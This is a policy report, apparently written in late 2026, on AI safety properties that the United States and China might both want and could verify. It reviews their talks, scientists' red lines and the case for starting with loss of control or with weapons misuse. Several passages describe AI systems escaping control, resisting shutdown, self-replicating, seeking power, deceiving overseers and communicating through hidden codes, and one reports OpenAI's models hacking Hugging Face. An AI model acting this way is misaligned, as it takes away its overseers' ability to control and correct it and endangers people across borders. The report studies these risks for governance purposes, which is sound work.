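# AI safety properties that rival states share an interest in confirming

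## What a shared safety property is and what rivals have agreed so far

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and each government treats the other's progress as a danger. President Donald Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's newest five-year plan contains a call to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, as Lonergan reports in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). But some dangers from AI would reach both countries no matter whose system caused them. If a Chinese system slipped out of its developers' control and spread across the internet, American networks would suffer too. A terrorist group that built a biological weapon with help from an American model could start an epidemic in either country. Both governments therefore have reason to ask what each would want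 to know about the other's AI, whoever is ahead.

### Safety properties and how they differ

An AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, and anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it. Training and running a model both take computing power, or compute, which in practice comes from specialised chips in large data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, keep the weights of their strongest models secret and sell access to the models. Other developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and nobody can later recall. Several of the best of these developers are Chinese. Many models now work as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a browser, program code or somebody's accounts. An agent can do damage without a person first acting on its answer.

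A safety property is a true-or-false statement about an AI system, or about how people run it, that is relevant to whether the system could cause great harm. An example is "Copies of this model run only in these four data centres." A statement like "We develop AI for good" doesn't qualify because no evidence could settle whether it is true.

A common-interest property is a safety property that each rival wants the other's systems to have, whoever is ahead. Suppose American officials want Chinese systems to have a working off switch whether China is behind or ahead, and would lose little by having one in their own systems. If Chinese officials would say the same about American systems, a working off switch is a common-interest property. Each government would probably also like the other's models to be weak, but they cannot base an agreement on that because neither would accept weak models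 for itself.

Confirming, or verifying, a property means gaining justified confidence that a rival's claim about it is true without relying on the rival's word. A signed declaration does not meet that standard. A test score produced by the rival meets it only if an outsider can tell which model was tested and that the same model is now in use.

How hard a safety property is to confirm depends on whether it belongs to the model, the way a developer runs the model, or the infrastructure. A property of the model, such as not resisting an order to stop, is copied along with the weights, although people who hold the weights can often train it away. Testing for it usually requires access to something the owner guards closely. Properties of how a developer runs the model include which accounts an agent may use, who must approve a new copy, and who reads the activity logs. A developer can change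 these arrangements in an afternoon, so an inspection is weak evidence about the following month. Infrastructure, meaning the chips, buildings, power supply and network connections, changes slowly, and some of it is visible from outside, but seeing a building reveals little about what the model inside is doing.

Shutdown, for example, covers two separate claims. Model-level shutdownability means that the model does not resist or evade an order to stop. Infrastructure-level shutdownability means that the operator can stop every copy by cutting off chips, power or network, whatever the model does. A developer with only infrastructure-level shutdownability might still be tolerably safe, but the developer of an open-weight model loses this ability once strangers run copies on their own machines.

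### The four tests

Before two rivals could rest an agreement on a property, it would have to pass four tests:

- Shared interest: each side wants the property to hold for the other's systems, whoever is ahead, and can live with it in its own.
- Precise wording: the two sides would give the same answer, case by case, on what counts as a breach.
- Observable compliance: an outsider could tell a side that keeps the promise from a side that breaks it.
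- Tolerable disclosure: checking reveals no more than a state can bear to reveal.

A property can pass three of these and fail the last, as an example of two competing bakeries that share a wall shows. Each owner wants the other's gas ovens off overnight, because a fire in one shop would burn down both. The rule is easy to state (no burner lit between midnight and four), and anyone who walked through the kitchen at two in the morning could see whether a burner was lit. But that visitor would also see the recipes, the suppliers' labels and tomorrow's new product, so neither owner will let the other in. The problem is the method of checking, since readings from a gas meter on the outside wall at midnight and again at four would show whether the ovens had been used and reveal almost nothing else. Much of the dispute about which properties rivals could confirm is over whether AI has anything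 like the gas meter.

There are five main candidates for a shared safety property. Confinement means that a system's weights, running copies and unauthorised actions stay within infrastructure that its developer has declared. This is already a practical worry, because OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others, in the summer of 2026 (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Shutdownability, in either of its two forms, means that the operators can stop the system. A rule against unsanctioned replication and self-improvement would mean that no system starts further working copies of itself, or makes itself or its successors more capable, without approval from an accountable human. A rule against weapons help to non-state actors would mean that models give terrorists and other private groups no real assistance towards weapons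 of mass destruction. Secure weights are weights that outsiders cannot steal, but it is doubtful that this property passes even the first test, since either state might prefer to steal the other's weights.

### The official talks, 2024 to 2026

The two governments have not named any of these candidates in the outcomes they have announced. The official record so far consists of a series of meetings, one definite statement about nuclear weapons, a channel for reporting incidents, and a phrase about human control that Chinese officials repeat often and American officials use less.

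The United States and China held their first government-to-government talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping had agreed to the talks at their California summit the previous November. The delegations issued no joint statement. The White House said the two sides had discussed AI safety and risk management, and that the American side had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. Chinese officials said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. Safety and export controls have come up together at nearly every meeting since.

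Six months later, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House readout that Lonergan quotes. This remains the two countries' most precise joint statement about AI. It concerns a single decision, and both states clearly share an interest in it. Human control is a property of how each state runs its nuclear forces, so it does not depend on which AI models either state builds. It does badly on the remaining tests, because an outsider would have to look inside nuclear command systems to confirm it, and these are among the things states are least willing to disclose.

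AI had only a small place at the Beijing summit of 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. The White House, in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), announced agreement on a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and grouped the results under business, farming and industry. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* that AI and cyber issues were only lightly discussed and that neither government's readout explicitly mentioned the competition over technology. Analysts who compared the two sets of announcements found "minor inconsistencies" on agriculture, tariffs and rare earths, according to Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). The AI governance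 centre at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai was more positive, crediting the summit with moving AI into a "more pragmatic framework" for strategic dialogue. The summit produced no commitment on AI, but what happened four months later partly supports the Fudan view.

More concrete steps came with Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. Shortly before the visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, and American officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that involve national security. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the AI talks were part of the regular trade consultations. Roytburg reports that China's commerce ministry called them the countries' first dialogue on AI, a description that leaves out the earlier talks in Geneva.

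The two presidents gave different public impressions of where this was going. On the morning of 24 September, Trump wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China's position was the same. Hours later, standing beside him, Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep the development of AI "always under human control". According to the Chinese foreign ministry's readout, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi also proposed that the two sides "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI".

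Both governments then published lists of outcomes, which match closely on AI. Each includes a new dialogue on risks and benefits and a bilateral communication channel for incidents, but they differ on the dialogue's name and the date of its next exchange. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and gives the date as "by November 2026", as Lonergan quotes it. The Chinese list, published by the state news agency, Xinhua, as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and gives the date as "in November 2026". The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue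 amid AI tensions*, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

Most researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, while the Trump administration uses it for AI in general. Whether an event counts as an "SI incident" could therefore depend on which meaning an official used. The governments have not cleared this up elsewhere. Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would call for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

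CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs from the visit, though analysts thought the new working groups might keep disputes from escalating. A day before the presidents met, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested to the UN Security Council that countries begin with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then create systems for governments to verify each other's commitments, and then a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have instead started with alerts, which are the easiest of the three to set up because each side decides for itself what to report.

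Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said it was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The same article reports that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails for fear of losing the American lead.

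Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains one sentence on AI, in which Xi called on both countries to coordinate against its safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The readout records no agreement on AI, and the remarks it attributes to Trump do not mention it.

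The American account, which comes mainly from spoken remarks, goes further. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to set up "minimum guardrails", and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but did not go into a definition. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Washington had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips just before the meeting, and that disputes over chips and export controls remained open afterwards.

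"Human control" is therefore the closest thing to a common formula, but its wording is imprecise. Nobody has specified which humans, which systems, or how quickly they must be able to intervene. The two governments may also have different dangers in mind. Lonergan observes that China sees the security risks of AI partly as risks to the regime and the Communist Party, so a Chinese official could consider something a loss of control that an American official would consider free speech.

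The next occasion is the summit of the G20 group of large economies in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026) lists "super intelligence" among the summit's headline themes. Trump said Xi would attend, according to a 5 December report by the Russian state agency RIA Novosti, *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

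None of the agreements reached from Geneva to Shenzhen includes verification. Lonergan notes that the September arrangements have no mechanism for enforcement or verification and so do not amount to arms control. Lonergan classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary and non-binding steps like those Washington and Moscow took during the Cold War to become more transparent to each other. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent described would come closest to addressing how safety properties could be confirmed. If it goes ahead, American and Chinese evaluators might at least come to measure the same things in the same way, which would help with precise wording. Each country would still test its own models and report its own results.

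## The case for starting with loss of control

Many AI scientists in China and the West, and some former American officials, think Washington and Beijing should first agree that AI systems must stay under human control. They worry about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and the operators cannot readily stop it. They argue that an escaped Chinese system would start out on its developer's machines and accounts, so people in China would probably suffer first. It could then spread to any country with an internet connection. No one would command the system, so it could not be used as a weapon. American officials therefore have reason to want Chinese developers to keep control of their systems, even if they assume Beijing's intentions are hostile. Chinese officials have the same reason to want American developers to keep control of theirs.

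Most arms control requires each side to give up something it would like to keep. Neither side wants a runaway AI system, so supporters of an agreement say it would not be a favour to the rival. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) wrote in *Ahead of Beijing*, after six days in Shanghai and Beijing that April, that common cause on such risks is "not a concession". Steven Kelly, a retired FBI agent now at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, presented a method for spotting early signs of loss of control that his team had adapted from intelligence work. The three came home believing there was a basis for structured dialogue, but they name no Chinese official who agreed and no specific point of agreement.

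### The scientists' red lines

The longest-running effort is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that four scientists began in October 2023. Two of them, Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The group's main tool is the red line, an act or capability that an agreement would forbid. At the first meeting, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, the scientists recommended immediately shutting down any system that crossed a red line, along with all its copies, though they didn't yet say what the lines were.

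They did so in Beijing in March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five:

- Autonomous replication or improvement: a system should be unable to make copies of itself, or to improve itself, unless people explicitly approve and help.
- Power seeking: no system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- Assisting weapon development: no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
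- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- Deception: no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it can or will cross the other lines.

The lines on replication, power seeking and deception are about loss of control, while the weapons line is mainly about people misusing a system that works as intended. The wording is loose in places, and American and Chinese inspectors could argue for years over what "unduly" means. The signatories also wanted governments to register the largest models and training runs, and to let developers sell abroad only if an international audit found their home country's rules good enough. The signatories included Zhang Peng, head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. The organisers reported in *Scientists Call For International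 Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) that senior Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" when they saw the statement, which is encouraging but does not commit anyone to act on it.

In Venice that September, the scientists discussed how to tell whether a line had been crossed. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls for agreements on emergency preparedness. It also asks developers of the most capable models to make a "safety case", a quantitative argument that would convince other scientists that a system is safe. The third request, which is the most relevant to rival states, is for public and philanthropic funding for research into methods that would let states check safety claims, eventually including each other's.

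The statement from the Shanghai meeting of July 2025 was more urgent than earlier ones. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* points out that those had placed the risks largely in the future, but the Shanghai signatories wrote that some existing systems had both the ability and the propensity to undermine their creators' control. They called for global red lines that outsiders could verify, which IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* describes as covering actions AI must never take. Several of the Beijing red lines had instead forbidden abilities. The change is useful because an action may leave a trace in a log or on a network, while finding an ability requires proper testing.

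The fifth meeting, in London in 2026, fits the case less well, because the scientists who had done most to bring loss of control to governments' attention gave priority to a different shared danger. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), they asked states to recognise a common threat from AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, and warned that non-state groups with little skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. Loss of control appears as one of the broader challenges ahead, and the signatories did not withdraw their earlier red lines.

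### The wider campaigns

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, has drawn far more support. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or Turing Award. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation. The call asks governments to agree on red lines, with enforcement, by the end of 2026. Its organisers call red lines "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree", since even rivals want to avoid disasters that cross borders.

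However, the campaign endorses no particular red line, and its examples range from nuclear launch decisions to the protection of children. Its many signatures are therefore weak evidence that the signatories would agree on a rule about control. With less than a month of 2026 left, the talks between Washington and Beijing have produced no such rule. The campaign's lead organisations have become more specific since its launch. In September 2026, they used AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) to urge limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same.

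More concrete proposals came from a closed session of the Athens Roundtable, an annual meeting on AI and law, where 76 experts from 16 countries discussed red lines in London in December 2025. On loss of control, The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports notable support, but not consensus, for banning models from updating their own weights while running, from having direct access to the hardware that hosts them or to large financial and cloud services, and from communicating with other AI systems through hidden codes. An inspector could at least look for a cloud account in a model's name, which is easier than deciding whether a model seeks power.

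Governments have little practice in writing rules like these. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers jurisdictions outside the United States and China. It found that their prohibitions address what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do.

### What the two governments say about control

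Scientists can agree on a danger that their governments rank much lower. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for overlap between the two countries' official and corporate concerns. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards and company papers. They read these in the original languages, marked 430 passages (241 Chinese and 189 American) by the risk or type of governance each discussed, and graded the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak. They left out international declarations because they wanted to see what each country tells its own people.

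The overlap was strong on two fairly ordinary risks, unreliable systems and systems that give users too little information about how they work. It was moderate on dangerous capabilities, which include both weapons and loss of control. Within that category, the overlap was greatest on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On model autonomy, self-replication and evasion of human control, there was some evidence of Chinese concern but much more discussion in the United States.

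This finding appears to favour starting with weapons, but it is dated. Executive bodies supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, and the researchers relied heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. The grades were also judgement calls, which two of the authors made separately and then reconciled.

Since then the two governments have almost swapped positions, at least in public. Chinese diplomats were already talking about control in July 2023, when China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that mankind must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". The remark appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection that MIRI, an American research institute, compiled to show Chinese willingness to cooperate, so it is not a balanced sample. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai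 Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) included "controllability" among its goals. In September 2025 Chinese standards officials made preventing loss of control a principle of their AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which is guidance, not law.

The most authoritative statement came from Xi, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he said that governments should keep AI "always under human control" and "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He also encouraged open source, although a developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer stop every copy.

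Specialists disagree about how much to read into this. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls it Xi's first known reference to loss of control specifically in AI. But she notes that "controllable" in Chinese policy can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, and she doubts that China's leaders clearly share the worry about systems pursuing their own aims. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thinks Beijing treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and took it more seriously as they neared the frontier. If Lu is right, Beijing's interest depends partly on who is ahead, whereas a common-interest property is supposed to matter to rival states regardless of who leads.

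American officials have moved the other way. Siddiqui and colleagues quote Vice President JD Vance saying that the AI future "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the council in September 2026 that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create new global governance. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the same meeting that "we could lose control of the future to AI". The administration seems to accept that the risk exists while rejecting most of what campaigners want done about it. Kelly and colleagues cite a newspaper profile of Treasury Secretary Bessent that describes a standing effort inside the government to monitor AI risks, including runaway systems.

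### How much speed control is worth

Kratsios's position shows the main weakness in the argument. Two governments can agree that an escaped system would be a disaster and still disagree about how much to slow down to avoid one. Supervision takes time because people have to test models, read logs and sometimes hold back a release.

Suppose an extra month of testing lowers the chance that a country's own system escapes by one percentage point, and that an escape would cost each country $1 trillion. The month is then worth $10 billion to the country that tests and another $10 billion to its rival. If the delay costs $15 billion in lost business and lost lead, neither country will accept it alone. If both accept it, each pays $15 billion and gains $20 billion, for a net gain of $5 billion. But each would do better by skipping its own tests while the other carried on, because it would gain $10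 billion and pay nothing.

The shared interest in preventing loss of control depends partly on trust. Each country has its own reasons to supervise its systems up to a point, whatever its rival does, but it will go further only if it believes the rival is doing the same. If an escaped system would harm its owner first, both countries have a reason to prevent escapes, but the case for a treaty is also weaker, because the more of the damage an owner would bear, the less it needs a treaty to make it careful.

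There are signs of this temptation. In the summer of 2025, Zheng Nanning, a Chinese computer scientist who had briefed the Communist Party's Politburo that April, warned that faster deployment could give a country temporary advantages while weakening human oversight, according to Concordia AI. Experts at the Athens Roundtable expected governments and companies to pass off superficial oversight as sufficient, on the grounds that winning the race matters more. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that AI safety had gained legitimacy in China as a possible policy priority but still ranked below economic growth.

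Supporters can reply that countries can agree on a red line without settling the pace of development. A rule that no model may hold its own cloud account, or disable its own off switch, costs developers almost nothing. In the example above, if a precaution with the same benefit cost $1 billion instead of $15 billion, each country would take it without being asked. An agreement would then mainly help each side see that the other had taken it.

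This reply works well for shutdown and for access to money and servers, but much less well for self-improvement. The Athens participants noted that AI systems already help to train and improve other AI systems, so any limit on this would reduce the speed that both countries are competing for.

Supporters hope that checking compliance will make the more demanding rules workable. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University asks whether trust should rest on unproven goodwill or on "mechanisms that leave deception harder and more costly". Supporters also have a Cold War precedent. Siddiqui and colleagues recall that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety to prevent unintended detonations. The precedent best fits rules that demand little. A safeguard against accidental detonation takes little away from a country's deterrent, whereas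 slowing AI research would make each side give up some of the lead it is trying to win or keep.

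## The case for starting with weapons in the hands of non-state actors

Some officials and experts would begin with a narrower promise that neither country's AI will help non-state actors, such as terrorists, criminals or lone individuals, build weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Officials who dismiss runaway AI as science fiction can make this promise as readily as those who fear it, because the danger comes from a person using a model that follows instructions.

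The promise would also require each government to give up little. Neither wants to arm terrorists, and a rule about terrorists doesn't restrict either country's missiles, submarines or army laboratories. A model's refusal to help someone grow a dangerous virus may inconvenience some honest biologists, but unlike a limit on self-improvement, it doesn't slow a company's work on its next model.

The need for an agreement may be even greater here than for loss of control, because an escaped system would probably harm its developer's country first, while a terrorist can choose a target in another country. Someone who plans to attack an American city with advice from a Chinese model puts China at little immediate risk, and the same is true with the countries reversed, so each country depends on the other's precautions.

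The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo shows how much skill matters. It had money and trained scientists but no state backing, and it killed more than a dozen people with the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Its biological attacks failed, in one case because members sprayed a harmless strain of anthrax used in vaccines. A capable AI model might have pointed out the mistake.

Few people want to carry out such an attack, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic does not expect attacks as soon as they become widely possible. But he sees a serious risk of a major attack when the chances are "added up across millions of people and a few years of time" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). As an invented example, suppose that ten people a year seriously try to start an epidemic with a model's help, and that each has a 2 per cent chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is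 about 18 per cent in a year and 45 per cent over three years. If only American models refused to help, the ten could turn to Chinese ones, so neither country could lower the risk very far alone.

### The duties states already have

Supporters can also point to UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which already binds every UN member. The Council adopted it unanimously in April 2004, with the United States, China and Russia all voting in favour, shortly after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan admitted selling nuclear technology abroad. It forbids states to give "any form of support" to non-state actors who try to make, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also pass and enforce laws against such attempts and against helping or financing them, and must guard related materials and control their export.

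"Related materials" includes technology on a country's own control list, so a government could arguably use the resolution to cover the weights of a model with dangerous knowledge of biology, though nobody had this in mind in 2004. A Security Council committee collects reports from governments on what they have done to carry out the resolution, but it has no inspectors and cannot punish anyone.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, goes further because it restricts states' own conduct. The United States, China and Russia are all members. Members may never develop, produce or keep biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, and they must prevent anyone on their territory from doing so. They may not transfer such agents "to any recipient whatsoever". The clause against assisting others mentions only states, groups of states and international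 organisations, but Resolution 1540 fills that gap by covering assistance to terrorists.

The convention has no verification system. During the negotiations the Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory, and the United States, which had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, settled for a treaty without inspections. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The Soviet Union went on to build a huge secret weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

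Negotiators tried again from 1995 to 2001 and drafted a protocol under which states would declare certain laboratories and accept visits to them. The United States rejected it. American officials argued that visits would miss determined cheats while exposing the country's biodefence work and its companies' trade secrets, so they thought the protocol failed on both observable compliance and tolerable disclosure. Biology makes both hard because the same equipment can produce vaccines or weapons, and a weapons-maker can grow a large stock from a tiny sample.

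American policy has since shifted, at least in words. The Carnegie Endowment reported that in September 2025 Trump told the UN his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system". NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, called this welcome and timely. The Trench's *A very thin gruel indeed* noted that the proposal lacked detail, but inferred from the scripted delivery that the whole administration had endorsed it. The proposal would use AI to check on biology, so it would not provide the checks on AI itself that an agreement on weapons help would need.

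### Who would start here

After the Beijing summit in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that one aim of talks with China was to keep powerful AI from non-state actors. He has since described the aim differently. In September he was open to discussing "shared risks" more generally, according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, and in November he stressed misunderstandings and testing practices. The incident-alert proposal he made that September did not include chip export controls, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, which showed that such talks can be kept separate from trade disputes, at least briefly.

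Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, gives the clearest Chinese statement of the position. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) sorts the possible subjects into misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and effects on society as a whole. Xiao calls the first "perhaps most promising" and would start with cyberattacks and biological misuse.

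Two details weaken this as support for a weapons agreement. First, Xiao's specific proposals concern cyberattacks, fraud and faked images. They include a list of infrastructure that nobody may attack and a voluntary "negative list" of forbidden cyber activities, but nothing comparable for biology. Second, Xiao says that effects on society, such as harm to children and lost jobs, may be the "easiest place" for the two governments to show goodwill. Xiao therefore distinguishes what is easy from what is worth doing first, and puts weapons and cyberattacks in the second group.

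Chinese officials have used similar language about terrorists. According to Xiao, the chair's statement from the July 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai called for more cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorist organisations, extremist groups and transnational criminal networks. Siddiqui and colleagues' document comparison, though dated, also found more overlap on weapons of mass destruction than on loss of control.

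### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

Amodei took the proposal to the Security Council on 23 September 2026. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that France convened the meeting, the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Speaking by video link, Amodei named two main dangers: misuse by people such as bioterrorists, and models that advance beyond their developers' control.

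Amodei's first proposal was a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, but accounts differ on whether his proposals formed a sequence. Roytburg puts verification second and alerts last. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists the proposals as areas for cooperation, in no stated order, and adds common standards for testing models. On either account, countries could promise first and work out how to check each other later.

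On its own, the ban would add little to the law. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states to develop biological weapons by any method, and Resolution 1540 already requires them to outlaw private attempts. A new agreement would be worth having if it stated what those duties mean for AI developers, for example that they must test a model for dangerous knowledge before releasing it. The convention's members have been stuck on verification, Amodei's second step, for fifty years.

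China's representative, Fu Cong, supported the aim but did not take up the proposal. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reports that he called for resolute action against the misuse of AI by terrorist organisations, extremist forces and transnational criminal groups, almost the same list as in Shanghai. The report mentions neither biological weapons nor verification. Fu also criticised exclusive "small circles" in technology and encouraged open source, which is hard to reconcile with any rule that depends on developers controlling who uses their models.

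Other governments were divided. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports that Russia's deputy representative said states should decide at the national level how to keep AI under human control. The United States opposed new global governance of AI, despite Trump's pledge on biological weapons a year earlier. According to Roytburg, Pakistan warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Many developing countries have long made the same complaint about export controls on nuclear and biological equipment, so a weapons agreement drafted only by Washington and Beijing could meet resistance elsewhere.

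Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres returned to the subject on 24 November, telling the Council that military AI capabilities were within reach of both states and non-state armed groups. It also reports that he asked for common methods to evaluate and verify risks. No state has yet offered the Council a text on AI and biological weapons.

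### Suspicion, proxies and the word "non-state"

States may agree about terrorists and still suspect each other. The US State Department has for years reported concerns that Chinese research could be used in biological weapons, which Beijing denies. In 2022, Russia accused the United States of running military biological work in Ukraine and asked the Security Council to investigate. Only China voted with Russia, and the United States, Britain and France voted against. In October 2026, Russia and 17 other countries asked the Secretary-General to review how the UN investigates alleged use of chemical and biological weapons, according to Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026). The major powers therefore disagree even about how to investigate an attack after it has happened.

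Supporters reply that Resolution 1540 passed amid the same suspicions because it did not require states to trust each other's laboratories. Even a government with a secret weapons programme would not want a sect or a lone biologist to have the same weapons. This is a fair argument that rival states share an interest, but it is less convincing on whether they could check each other's models. An inspector testing what information about pathogens a model can provide might also learn what the host government knows.

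A non-state actor may also be a proxy for a government that denies the connection. Resolution 1540 covers this case because it defines a non-state actor as a person or body "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". A government that disowns a militia therefore has a duty to keep these weapons from it, and a government that secretly supplies the militia has broken the rule against support, though the connection may be hard to prove. Contagious diseases are at least a poor weapon for a proxy, since the epidemic could reach the sponsor.

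Cyberattacks are harder to fit into the scheme. In March 2025, the US Justice Department charged employees of i-Soon, a private Chinese company, with hacking on behalf of Chinese security agencies. If private firms do such work for governments, a ban on helping "non-state" hackers would lead to constant disputes about who counts. An agreement limited to biological and other mass-casualty weapons would avoid most of these disputes, which is a reason to treat cyberattacks separately, although Xiao groups them with such weapons.

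The word "terrorist" causes similar trouble. In August 2026, another Chinese envoy, Sun Lei, urged the Council to keep new technologies from the "three forces" of violent terrorism, ethnic separatism and religious extremism, according to Xinhua's *China calls for effective governance of emerging technologies to fight terrorism* (2026). Sun named the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur group that the United States removed from one of its terrorist lists in 2020. American officials would not accept a rule that might treat peaceful separatists as terrorists. The agreement could avoid this problem by following Resolution 1540, which needs no list of groups because its rules depend on the type of weapon and the absence of state authority.

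The hardest problem is that "non-state" describes the user, not what the model can do. A scientist in an army laboratory and a scientist in a garage can type the same question and get the same answer. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reports that Anthropic has published cases in which scientific researchers used its models to develop biological weapons. A researcher's job title does not show whether the work is for a government, a group or only the researcher.

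The promise must therefore become a rule about something that evaluators can examine. They could check whether a model can give such help, whether it refuses, or how its developer decides whom to serve. A rule about whom developers serve would let each government keep unrestricted models for its own laboratories, but it would do nothing about open-weight models. Safeguards can also block legitimate users. Roytburg reports that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Council that closed American models had refused to help his team fight off the attack on the company that summer, so the team used an open Chinese model.

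One advantage of starting with non-state misuse is that foreign evaluators can usually access the models they would need to test. Unless terrorists steal a model, they can misuse only those available to the public. Chinese experts could question an American model through a customer account, and American experts could download a Chinese open-weight model and test it in the United States, without either side entering the other's data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so the governments would have to arrange accounts. The evaluators would also need to know which answers would help someone build a weapon, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret.

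## The case for limiting computing power and capability instead

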